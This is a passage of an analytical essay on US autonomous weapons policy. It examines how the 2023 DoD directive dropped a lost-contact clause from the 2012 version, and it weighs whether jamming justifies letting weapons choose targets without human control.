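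The last row of the table may matter more. The 2012 directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed ships and bases without senior approval. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that people there were close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The operator of an uncrewed boat can do so only through the communications link. The 2023 directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions suggest that such a weapon should stop by itself when jamming cuts off its operator, but the directive never states this outright, so a developer could read it differently.

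No public explanation of the change seems to address the missing lost-contact clause. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* gives the department's general reasons for the revision (new technology, changes in its own structure and a different security environment) and reports that the core of the policy stayed the same. Breaking Defense quotes a description of the revision at its release as "not a major policy change". Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, comments on the changes that seemed most significant and doesn't mention this one. Human Rights Watch (2023) doesn't mention it either, although it criticises the removal of several references to "control" and the replacement of a duty to "ensure" that weapons work properly with one to provide "sufficient confidence". A defence official told the organisation that a reference to losing control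 had been removed "for technical accuracy". The department may have considered the lost-contact clause redundant, but that is a guess.

A newer version may have replaced the 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) described the 2023 text as still current when the president signed the memo.

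### Whether jamming justifies autonomy

Jamming is one of the best arguments for letting a weapon act alone. If every drone aborts its mission when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat a fleet with a radio transmitter. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts a drone's video during the last few hundred metres of an attack, and both sides have added software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already marked. Predictable behaviour after losing contact makes civil aviation safer, but in war an enemy who knows a drone's return route can wait beside it.

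US military planners also cite speed as a reason for autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The doctrine warns that the pace of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The speed argument is separate from the one about jamming, which can cut off a drone looking for trucks even when there is plenty of time for human approval. A defence against incoming missiles may have too little time for that approval even over a perfect link.

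The case against letting a weapon choose its own targets when it loses contact is that this removes human judgment when the situation is most likely to have changed. A ceasefire may have begun, the soldiers in a building may have surrendered, or civilians may have moved in, and nobody can send the weapon that information. Jamming also means that an enemy is nearby and may be trying to deceive the weapon. If losing contact always makes the weapon choose its own targets, the enemy can put out decoys and then jam it. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which it says includes both the judgment and the physical ability to prevent harm. Jamming takes away the operator's physical ability to do so.

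How long a weapon acts on an old decision matters a great deal. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its video 500 metres from a tank, it hits the tank 20 seconds later. A child could run into the road in that time, but the pilot's decision is still recent and concerns that particular tank. A drone that searches for two hours after losing contact is acting on a decision made before anyone knew what it would find.

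Jamming therefore justifies a good deal of autonomy in navigating, avoiding attack and finishing a strike on a target that a person has just chosen. It doesn't by itself justify letting a weapon choose new targets, which the 2012 clause ruled out. Some military planners would reply that an enemy without such a rule will have an advantage, and they could be right about some battles. But a weapon that needs its operator to recognise a surrender still can't recognise one when the link is jammed.
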